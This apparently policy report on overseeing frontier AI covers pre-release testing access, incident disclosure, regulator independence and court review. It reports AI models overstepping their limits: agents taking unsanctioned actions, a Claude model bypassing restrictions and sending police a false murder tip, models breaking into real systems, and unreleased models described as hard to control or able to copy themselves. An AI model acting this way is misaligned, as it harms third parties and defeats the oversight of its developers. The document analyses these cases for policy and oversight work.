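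The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* supports a narrow bill on frontier safety but would keep AISI as a technical body rather than have it enforce the law. Concern about companies refusing tests arose soon after AISI was founded. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported MPs' concern that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park.

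### The record of access in 2025 and 2026

There is no public count of the major models that outside bodies tested before release. In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested".

The two largest institutes have published totals, but these don't show whether companies' cooperation is enough. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Only some of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations involved unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Adding the two figures would be a mistake because AISI counted models while CAISI counted evaluations, and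 the institutes have tested some of the same models.

Google DeepMind gave AISI its Gemini 3 model before release, according to the question put to Narayan. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. In the US, CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta is on neither list, but an outside security firm, Irregular, was testing one of its models that summer when the model accidentally reached the internet.

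A company can also say that outsiders tested a model without naming the testers. xAI did this in its reply to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Readers cannot judge whether an unnamed tester was competent or independent.

Testers often receive a version of the model with weaker safeguards than the public gets. Developers supply such versions to CAISI, and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had shared one with outsiders. Tests of these versions show what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how often the finished product would misbehave. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) separates the model, which is the trained network, from the system a company builds around it with filters, data and a user interface. One model can be part of many systems with very different risks.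 In AISI's July 2026 tests, for example, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but AISI had given them internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, so ordinary customers should not expect the same 8% rate.

Information about how long testers have access to models is poor. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to research the periods that developers and testers had disclosed, and checked some of the results. Many evaluations had no disclosed length, so an average of the rest could be too high or too low. A company has more reason to publish the figure if it gave testers three weeks rather than three days.

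There is also no public count of the releases that outside findings changed. The safety gaps AISI finds do not by themselves keep a model off the market. People were already using Claude and Gemini when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) named both among the models with major gaps. Developers may have narrowed the gaps before release, but they decide how much to narrow them. The Future of Life Institute found that outside testers at Google DeepMind hand over their data, and the company's own experts then rate how severe the problems are and write the reports.

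The best-documented refusal came in September 2026, when Anthropic reportedly released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time the company had left AISI out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before. But the decision worried people in Whitehall and at AISI, according to Financial Times sources cited in Ticong's (2026) *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

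This is close to what supporters of statutory power predicted. Models in the Mythos series are among the most capable attackers AISI has tested, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in July. Anthropic's memorandum with AISI evidently did not guarantee access to every model. Still, a refusal doesn't show that a company has something to hide. A developer can be under pressure from another government, as the White House's request that autumn showed.

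The refusal became public because insiders talked to a newspaper. If the government doesn't say which models AISI tests, it presumably won't announce which ones AISI couldn't get access to, so there may have been other refusals.

### Accidents that developers find late

Cooperation also means telling people when something has gone wrong. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. Models had bypassed restrictions, accessed data they were not entitled to and submitted a form they should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases as having "minimal real-world impact" and being much less severe than the break-ins the company had reported in July and September.

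An Anthropic model used a Philadelphia police form to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the company told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

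The main failure was in monitoring. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even if the company had called the police the day it found out, it would have been more than two months late.

Anthropic says that when Claude can't complete a task, it tends to work around the obstacle instead of stopping. In the police case, the company thinks the model was producing example text and not trying to mislead anyone. It has cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works, and it has briefed the White House and the affected agencies. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check its claim that the impact was small. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI who now works at the oversight laboratory Transluce, found the disclosure encouraging but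 said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports both Anthropic's explanation and Stosz's criticism.

An earlier case supports Stosz. After OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and found three in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator that was going to investigate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. METR had no power to compel Anthropic to do this, so the episode counts in favour of voluntary arrangements, but it also shows that a company can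 search in good faith and miss something, and that preparing evidence for an outsider can make it look again.

Other companies have been less ready to disclose incidents. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached the company, according to reporting summarised by Bot Mutiny.

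Under a voluntary system, the company that searches hardest for incidents and publishes the most will appear to have the most dangerous models. Anthropic's long list of incidents may reflect the size of its search, which covered 481 million records, as much as bad behavior by its models. A rival that searched less would have a shorter list and more favorable press coverage. This is a good reason to require every developer to search and report, even if one trusts the companies that already do.

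### Models that never reach the public

Pre-release testing does not cover models that companies never release, and such models may be becoming more common. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that these models are far more powerful than the companies' public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

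The sources are anonymous and nobody outside the companies can inspect the models, so these accounts are hard to check. Neither company denied them in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. It had already delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported in September that both companies were pausing some training and releases, though neither was stopping entirely.

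Anthropic concedes the main point in its reply. A company that judges a model too dangerous to sell may be acting responsibly, but without a planned release, there is no occasion for an outside test. AISI and CAISI could therefore be least likely to see the most dangerous models. Unreleased models are still being used. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

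Outside testing before internal use is possible. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its external tests were complete before it deployed the model broadly inside the company. If that is accurate, an agreement with AISI or CAISI could set the same deadline. But a single round of tests would not be enough, because companies keep training their models and giving them new tools.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, looked for ways to detect AI systems outside human control without the companies' help. They interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of trace, such as conversations that users post online, unexpected network connections and behaviour that goes far beyond what a task requires. They concluded that an independent body could usefully begin monitoring now, with money from outside the industry. But the companies hold much of the most telling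 evidence, including internal logs. *Signals in the Noise* rates the chance of spotting a system that copies itself across computers as low from public sources and high with a regulator's access. Outsiders would presumably see least when a developer ran its own model on its own machines.

### What legal powers would have changed

The table lists what a government with suitable powers could have done in five cases from 2026, assuming it had the staff to use them.

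| Case | What legal powers could have changed | What they would have left |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic would have had to provide it or face a penalty | Anthropic could have kept the model out of the UK, or the US could have forbidden it to share |
| Anthropic found a January break-in only in August | An inspector with access to the logs might have found it sooner | A duty to report would have had no effect before August |
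| The police learned of a false tip after 81 days | A 72-hour deadline would have saved six days | The 72 days before anyone noticed |
| Google did not disclose its May incident | Google would have had to tell officials, if the duty covered minor break-ins | The public might still not have known, if the reports were confidential |
| Anthropic and OpenAI use models they may never release | Officials could have tested the models and limited their use | Researchers would still lack a reliable way to control the models |

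A legal power to require access would have made the clearest difference. Reporting duties would have done less, because the false tip and the Google incident probably fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. The public can't tell, however, whether either company filed a report. To catch accidents like these, a law would have to require monitoring and cover near misses.

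But Anthropic published far more in October than any law required, and it might have published less if each item had exposed it to a fine. A legislature could reduce this disincentive by punishing companies for concealing incidents or failing to look for them, but not for every incident they report.

A law would also have to specify what a developer must hand over for testing. eWeek points out that a testing requirement could cover the underlying model alone or the full agent, with its tools, passwords and internet access. A developer could satisfy the narrower requirement and then give the agent access to a live network, even though no tester had tried the agent with that access.

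The June order against Anthropic worked within hours, but the power to stop a model does not give officials better evidence about it. The companies still hold most of the evidence officials would need to use that power well.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A published access log would help most in judging whether voluntary cooperation is enough. For each major model, AISI or CAISI could list when it requested and received access, which version it got, how long it had before release and whether the developer changed anything as a result. To protect commercial secrets, the institutes could leave out technical findings and publish each entry some months late. The case for compulsion would be much weaker if the log showed that developers regularly gave access to their most capable models and delayed releases after bad results, but a voluntary system would be hard to defend if refusals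 and short deadlines clustered around those models.

Refusals under a binding law would be just as informative. The EU AI Office has been able to enforce its demands since August 2026, while AISI still has to ask, so the same developers now face both systems. Suppose both bodies seek the next Mythos model. If AISI gets it earlier and with deeper access, its supporters are right that companies show an adviser more than they show a regulator. If only the Office gets it, legal power made the difference. Anthropic might also withhold the model from the European market, which would show how much the Office's power can disadvantage the people it is meant to protect. A fair comparison would need several models and information from the Office about what it requested, which it doesn't always have to publish.

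For internal models, the useful figure is the time between an incident and its discovery. Anthropic has given enough dates to calculate this for two incidents, which took about seven months and 72 days to discover. If every developer published these intervals, and an outside inspector checked a sample of the logs for missed incidents, governments could see whether companies can supervise their internal models.

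## Whether an overseer can be independent of a government that invests in AI

Even an institute with full access to models and logs could give a misleading account of them if the government it answers to wanted favorable findings. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, usually starts with pressure from companies. But ministers who have invested public money in AI may want the industry to succeed even before any company lobbies them.

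### How investment could soften a finding

Suppose AISI finds that a new American model would help almost anyone break into a hospital's computers. The model's developer is considering building a large data centre in the north of England, and the government has spent a year trying to persuade it to do so.

The same minister, Narayan, would probably handle both the finding and the data centre. After the July reorganisation, Penketh of BCS, the professional body for British IT, reported that Narayan works in both the Cabinet Office, which hosts AISI, and the business department. The two departments also share the governance of the Sovereign AI Fund, according to Raconteur, a business magazine. Without suppressing the finding, Narayan could ask for another round of tests, which is often a reasonable request, and announce the data centre in the meantime.

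AISI's managers also have a budget to defend. Their extra £120 million came in the same package as new money for the Fund, and HM Treasury justified the security spending partly because it "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here". AISI can still publish bad news, but its managers might wonder whether the Treasury would keep funding it if it published too much.

Officials who want an AI company to invest in a data centre have reason to ask the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to be tactful with that company. The UK's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covers infrastructure investment, the use of AI in public services, and information-sharing with AISI, so a dispute over one could harm cooperation on the others.

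AISI will also need access to the developer's next model. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Some AISI researchers came from those companies and may hope to return.

Publication would then hurt the government politically. Ministers who had praised the developer would have to explain themselves, and if civil servants were using the model, opposition MPs would ask why.

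These pressures can weaken a finding even if each is slight. If a finding had to pass through five people, each with a 90% chance of leaving it intact, the full version would reach the public only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Interviews with all five might not reveal any improper behavior.

An overseer's bias towards its government can also affect what it chooses to test. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, while taking important steps against some risks, especially to national security. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons protects the state from attackers, but studying software that profiles prisoners could embarrass the state, which is the customer. AISI does the first kind of work and has said since 2025 that it will not focus on bias in AI systems. A small institute has good reasons to specialise, but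 this choice is also more comfortable for ministers.

The UK invests mainly in British firms and computers, while AISI mostly tests American models, so the state rarely owns a share of what it tests. This weakens the financial conflict. Isomorphic Labs, which Raconteur gives as an example of the firms the Fund backs, is a partial exception because it belongs to the same group as Google DeepMind. An investor also has reason to want to learn of faults early. A national interest can make an overseer too harsh as well as too lenient. For example, CAISI's mission to promote American competitiveness gives it more reason to publicise the faults of a Chinese model than those of an American one.

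### Three American agencies that did both jobs

The US has several times made one agency responsible for both promoting and regulating an industry. Congress or the executive later tried to separate the two jobs in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil.

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to license the plants. By the early 1970s, critics accused the commission of playing down safety problems that might slow the industry. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some scientists from its own laboratories questioned whether the systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency.

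The split had a disappointing start. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, where much of the staff had come from the old agency. No American commercial reactor has had a comparable accident since, but the split alone doesn't explain that record, because the industry and the NRC also changed operator training and inspections after 1979.

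The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar dual mandate from 1958. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, an internal FAA memo had suggested making the airline qualify again for its operating certificate, but the FAA let it keep flying. That October, Congress made safety the agency's highest priority and removed most of its duty to promote aviation. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that the change was meant to address public perceptions and did not require the agency to alter its organisation or functions.

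Flying in the US became much safer over the next two decades, largely because airlines and the FAA shared data and fixed the hazards they found. But in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and a House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The 1996 law had changed the agency's mandate, but the FAA still depended on the manufacturer's engineers. This dependence is the closest parallel to AI, where developers also employ many of the people best able to judge the product.

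The Minerals Management Service leased offshore oil fields, collected billions of dollars a year from the companies and inspected their rigs. Government investigators reported in 2008 that some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with company employees. In 2010 they found that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. That April an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A month later the Interior Secretary ordered the agency to be split up, and by October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, revenue and safety.

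The new safety bureau kept many of the old one's habits. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the bureau was still investigating incidents under policies from before the spill. The money had never gone to the inspectors, and most of it went to the Treasury, but it still shaped what the agency's leaders regarded as success.

These three agencies are a biased sample because they failed publicly, and nobody knows how they would have performed without the reforms. Still, their histories suggest that a government can move the job of promoting an industry to another office in a year or two, but that the staff's habits and reliance on the industry last much longer.

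### Four questions for an AI body

The precedents suggest four questions about any overseer: who can dismiss its head, who sets its budget, whether the body that houses it promotes AI, and whether it can publish without approval. The table includes the NRC for comparison.

| Body | Who controls the head | Who sets the budget | Does the host promote AI? | Can it publish without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
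| AISI | The government, without limits in a statute | The Treasury and Cabinet Office, with Parliament's approval | Yes | No legal right |
| CAISI | The Commerce Secretary | Congress and the Commerce Department | Yes | No legal right |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission, within the EU budget | Yes | The Commission issues formal decisions |
| New York's DIGIT | The Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints | The state, which recovers the cost from developers | Not as its main work | Must publish an annual report |
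| NRC | The President appoints five members to fixed terms | Congress, which recovers most of the cost from licensees | No (nuclear power) | Yes |

AISI does badly on all four questions. Since July, its host has been responsible for spreading AI through the civil service. A UK government fact sheet says a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government will "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth. The Prime Minister moved AISI there without a vote and could move it again.

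AISI's record on independence is better than its legal position. It has published results that embarrassed developers, and it disclosed the harm its own tests had caused. The Prime Minister's office also released de Zoete and Burnikell's letter about losing control of AI.

The letter is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the Prime Minister had reasons to welcome it. Burnham was about to announce his principles for the G20, and The Straits Times reported him saying there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. The passages he read out did not criticise any particular company or government investment. He also made the decision to publish the letter. In Byrne's transcript, he tells the MPs, "I will make this letter public this afternoon". A harder test of independence would be a finding against a model that the civil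 service uses, in a week when the model's developer was due to announce a British data centre.

DIGIT does best on independence among the AI bodies in the table, because Empire AI, New York's main computing investment, is outside DIGIT's host department. But DIGIT has hardly begun work and has far less technical expertise than AISI.

### Company credits and the AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on AI companies for up to two-thirds of its announced resources. The government will put in £100 million. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

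Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash. A lab can spend cash with any supplier, but credits only with the company that issued them. Credits may also cost the donor much less than their face value. If serving £1 of usage cost a company 40p, £100 million of credits would cost it £40 million, or less if the lab did not use them all.

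The lab will look for new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, so it is not an oversight body. A biologist can use Claude for that work without having to judge Anthropic. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but the government had not named a director, a site or a starting date when Stan wrote, so it is too early to say how independent it will be.

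The risk to oversight is indirect. The lab will work with Britain's medicines regulator to inform the rules for medicines designed by AI, and its partners include companies with a commercial interest in those rules. AISI tests whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could help someone make a biological weapon. If a finding led ministers to restrict one of these models, it could also deprive a flagship public laboratory of a tool it relied on. Losing the companies' contribution would be awkward, because the Treasury has called it "a vote of confidence".

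Nvidia's gift to British research raises fewer problems. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that the chipmaker will give academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents $50 million of computing a year for five years. Researchers can presumably use it to run any open-weight model. Nvidia still gains customers who know its chips, and a laboratory that builds its work around the gift will want it renewed in 2031.

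A government could reduce the dependence by getting the credits in advance, under a written agreement that bars the company from withdrawing them after an unwelcome result. It could also budget enough cash to switch to another supplier.

### The case for staying close

People who favour an overseer inside government reply that a separate body may have less information and influence. The Prime Minister quoted the AISI directors' letter to MPs a day after it arrived, whereas an outside regulator would probably have had to publish a report and wait for an answer. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment shows how weak a detached adviser can be. It gave both parties expert advice but did not regulate anyone, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

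Closeness to government also gives an institute political backing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, because the developers are American. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Anthropic's decision as its second refusal in a month. By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Its reason is unclear, but a prime minister can raise such a dispute with the White House more easily than the head of a small independent agency can.

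An overseer can also be accountable without being fully separate from government. Rost asks whether an overseer can see what a company does, make it justify itself before an independent forum and impose consequences. Rost gives the top rating to the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices, although the agency is part of a government department and the President can dismiss its head. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, takes advice at public meetings and can order recalls. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that open procedures can partly substitute for separation.

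A drawback of the argument from influence is that companies can be close to the government too. Burnham's November intervention also drew on direct conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic. This time the companies and AISI apparently agreed that someone had to step in. If they disagreed, AISI would be competing for the Prime Minister's attention with companies that could offer jobs and data centres.

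### Safety conditions on public investment

Investment can also give a government leverage over AI developers. A ministry that pays for a developer's computers can require the developer to accept tests in return, without waiting for a new law on AI.

President Biden's order of January 2025 on AI data centres is the clearest example. It offered companies federal land in return for meeting security standards and helping the government evaluate what their models meant for national security. President Trump revoked the order that July. The EU's research programme has a milder version, in which applicants must assess the ethical problems of any AI they plan to develop or use, and reviewers can add requirements before releasing the grant.

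Governments have imposed tougher conditions for other purposes. Chipmakers that took American subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 had to agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years, and the government could reclaim the money if they broke the agreement. The same kind of contract could require a developer to give a testing institute white-box access before each release and to report near misses. Canada could try this, because it has not yet settled the terms of its support for 500 megawatts of computing.

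Conditions on public money bind only the companies that want it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can pay for most of their computing privately, so a strict condition might fall mainly on smaller firms with less dangerous models. The investing department would also have a reason to waive a condition that delayed its own project. A contract could guard against this by requiring the testing institute to confirm in writing, before each payment, that it had received the promised access.

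### Remedies and what they cost

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes moving CAISI, the US institute, out of the Commerce Department and making it an independent regulator under a permanent statute. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the new regulator would need years to build up the staff and contacts that CAISI already has. The FAA's experience suggests that the regulator would still need AI companies' engineers.

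Fixed terms protect a head who delivers bad news, but they also protect an incompetent one, and they work only while governments respect them. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, years before his term ended. The Treasury pays for Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts, but a committee of MPs can veto the appointment or dismissal of its chair. Parliament could give AISI the same protection without moving it out of government.

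An industry levy would free an overseer from relying on the Treasury for money and make those who create the risk pay for the checks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs this way. But there are so few frontier developers that losing one could leave the budget well short. To prevent this, a legislature would need to set the total each year and divide it among the remaining developers. Ministers could also treat the levy as a reason to stop public funding for the overseer.

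Of these remedies, a duty to publish may offer the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It became independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, it publishes its findings, and the department must answer its safety recommendations within 90 days. AISI could remain an adviser with a similar right to publish and to receive a reply. Companies might then share less with it, and attackers might learn something useful from what it publishes. AISI could withhold technical details for a fixed period that ministers could not extend on their own.

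Limits on moving between overseer and company are harder to get right, because AISI recruits from the companies it tests. If AISI paid 20 leavers a year £100,000 each to stay out of the industry for 12 months, it would spend £2 million, or about 3% of its £66 million budget before the October increase. The larger problem would be that some researchers would never join, because they would not want to spend a year away from frontier AI work.

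A less burdensome rule is recusal, where people step aside from decisions about companies they have ties to. It suits a junior tester better than the head of an organisation. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. In 2026 he took a senior role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to manage. ARIA invests in AI and does not oversee it, but the same question would arise if the person deciding what AISI tests also worked for a developer.

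## What courts can do

A developer can ask a court to review an overseer's decision if it believes the overseer has favoured a rival or punished the developer for speaking out. Courts can also order a company to comply with an overseer's lawful demand, and they can use an overseer's findings as evidence in disputes about harm.

### Review, enforcement and evidence

Anthropic sought judicial review in March 2026, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The judges had to decide only whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude the company in the way it did, not whether it should use Anthropic's models.

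An overseer can also go to court itself to enforce its demands. If the US Federal Trade Commission suspected a developer of misleading customers about its safety tests, and the developer refused a demand for the test logs, the agency would have to ask a federal judge for an order. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Morton Salt*, the judge would mainly check that the agency has authority to ask, that the demand is clear and that the documents are relevant. A developer that defies the judge's order is in contempt of court and can face fines that grow until it obeys. The European Commission can fine a developer for such a refusal without first going to court, so judges become involved only if the developer appeals.

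In the Pentagon dispute, a court also used findings from government reviews as evidence. The government had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in June 2025 it gave Claude its highest cloud security authorisation for unclassified data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited both reviews in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) when it concluded that the Pentagon had not previously seen Anthropic's usage limits as a security risk.

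An oversight body's findings could also help people who sue over harm caused by AI. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's server and wipes it, months after a government institute reported that the same model tended to break into other people's systems. American courts can usually admit the findings of an official investigation in a civil case unless they appear untrustworthy. In England, the Court of Appeal allowed an air accident report as evidence in a damages claim in 2014. The institute's report would be good evidence that the developer could have foreseen the break-in, but weaker evidence that better safeguards would have prevented it, especially if the testers had turned off the developer's filters.

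Using findings this way could make developers more guarded with testers. Congress addressed a similar problem in aviation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages, although the parties can still use the facts that investigators collected. The same rule for AISI or CAISI would keep the testers out of other people's lawsuits, but injured people would lose some of the few independent findings about a model.

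### Appeals against the EU AI Office

In another hypothetical case, the European Commission decides in 2027 that a developer hid a model's test results, fines it €300 million and orders it to restrict the model. The developer has about two months to challenge the decision before the General Court in Luxembourg. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. The losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law.

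The judges have more control over the fine than over the order. They can annul the order if it is unlawful, but it is then up to the Commission to decide again. Article 101 of the AI Act gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount the Commission set. A developer that appeals could therefore end up paying more.

Appealing doesn't suspend the order. The developer would have to ask separately for a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue doesn't normally count, though it might if the company would go out of business before the ruling.

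On complex technical questions, EU judges ask whether the Commission's evidence was accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. They would not test the model again, so they could reject a careless evaluation even if the model was dangerous.

Few others can challenge such a decision. Member states can, but a business or person the decision is not addressed to normally has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. The Court of Justice has interpreted this test strictly since 1963. A software firm that had built its product on the restricted model would probably fail the test, because thousands of other firms would be in the same position. A campaign group that went to court to make the Office investigate a model would probably fail too, since the Office can decide not to act even on an alert from its own scientific panel.

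These appeals can take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the dispute ended only in October 2024, when the Court of Justice upheld the fine's annulment. If an AI developer won its appeal after that long, the Commission could repay a fine with interest, but a frontier model that had been ordered off the market would be long obsolete.

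### Judicial review in the UK

The classic grounds of judicial review in the UK come from a 1984 case about a ban on trade unions at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A public body acts unlawfully if it exceeds or misunderstands its powers (illegality), reaches a decision no reasonable body could reach (irrationality) or treats people unfairly in reaching it (procedural impropriety). People can also rely on the Human Rights Act 1998. In England and Wales, they must normally apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest. The unions lost the GCHQ case. The judges thought the government would normally have had to consult the unions, but accepted its view that consultation would have endangered national security.

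These grounds hardly apply to AISI's work. A developer can refuse a test, so a request for access takes away none of its rights, and it does not have to change or withdraw a model after a critical report. If AISI published a trade secret, the developer could sue for breach of confidence, but that would be a private claim, not a review of AISI's judgement. Courts sometimes review non-binding documents. In 2021, for example, the Supreme Court confirmed that they can intervene when following official guidance would mean breaking the law, but AISI's technical advice is unlikely to have that effect.

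Courts could review much more if ministers acted on AISI's findings under a statute. A court could quash regulations that went beyond the powers Parliament had granted. If Parliament gave a regulator the power to halt a model's deployment, as the Commons committee wants, a developer could challenge each halt. AISI's test would then be part of the evidence for the decision, and its researchers might have to defend their methods. British courts could not strike down the statute itself, although they could declare it incompatible with human rights.

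### The American rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people challenge the final decisions of federal agencies. A decision is final when the agency has made up its mind and legal consequences follow. A judge can set the decision aside if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. This last ground usually means the agency ignored something important or gave reasons its own records do not support. A CAISI test report is probably not a final decision, because it doesn't require anyone to act.

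Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still respect an agency's findings of fact and any discretion Congress has given it. This matters for AI because agencies mostly rely on laws Congress wrote before frontier models existed.

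Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to reject a federal plan for moving electricity generation away from coal. In February 2026 it struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, though only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. If an agency used an old statute about something else to require a licence for every frontier model, the requirement would be an obvious target for a challenge under the doctrine.

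Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without a plausible basis in statute, and that this helps explain the voluntary design of Executive Order 14409. If developers submit their models by agreement, no agency has made a final decision, and courts may have nothing to review. The arrangement suits a government that wants discretion, and large developers may like it too if they expect to influence how officials use that discretion.

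Official pressure can still be unlawful if it amounts to coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let a gun rights group pursue its claim that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its views. The same department now houses DIGIT. A developer making a similar claim would need evidence that officials had threatened it and were punishing speech. A polite request to delay a model, like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6, would be hard to challenge this way.

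### Two courts on the Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about buying software rather than testing it, but it has produced detailed rulings on what the government may do to a frontier developer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice. Anthropic challenged the other designation in a district court in San Francisco, and filed both cases on 9 March 2026.

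| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest known step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case; still open in mid-November |

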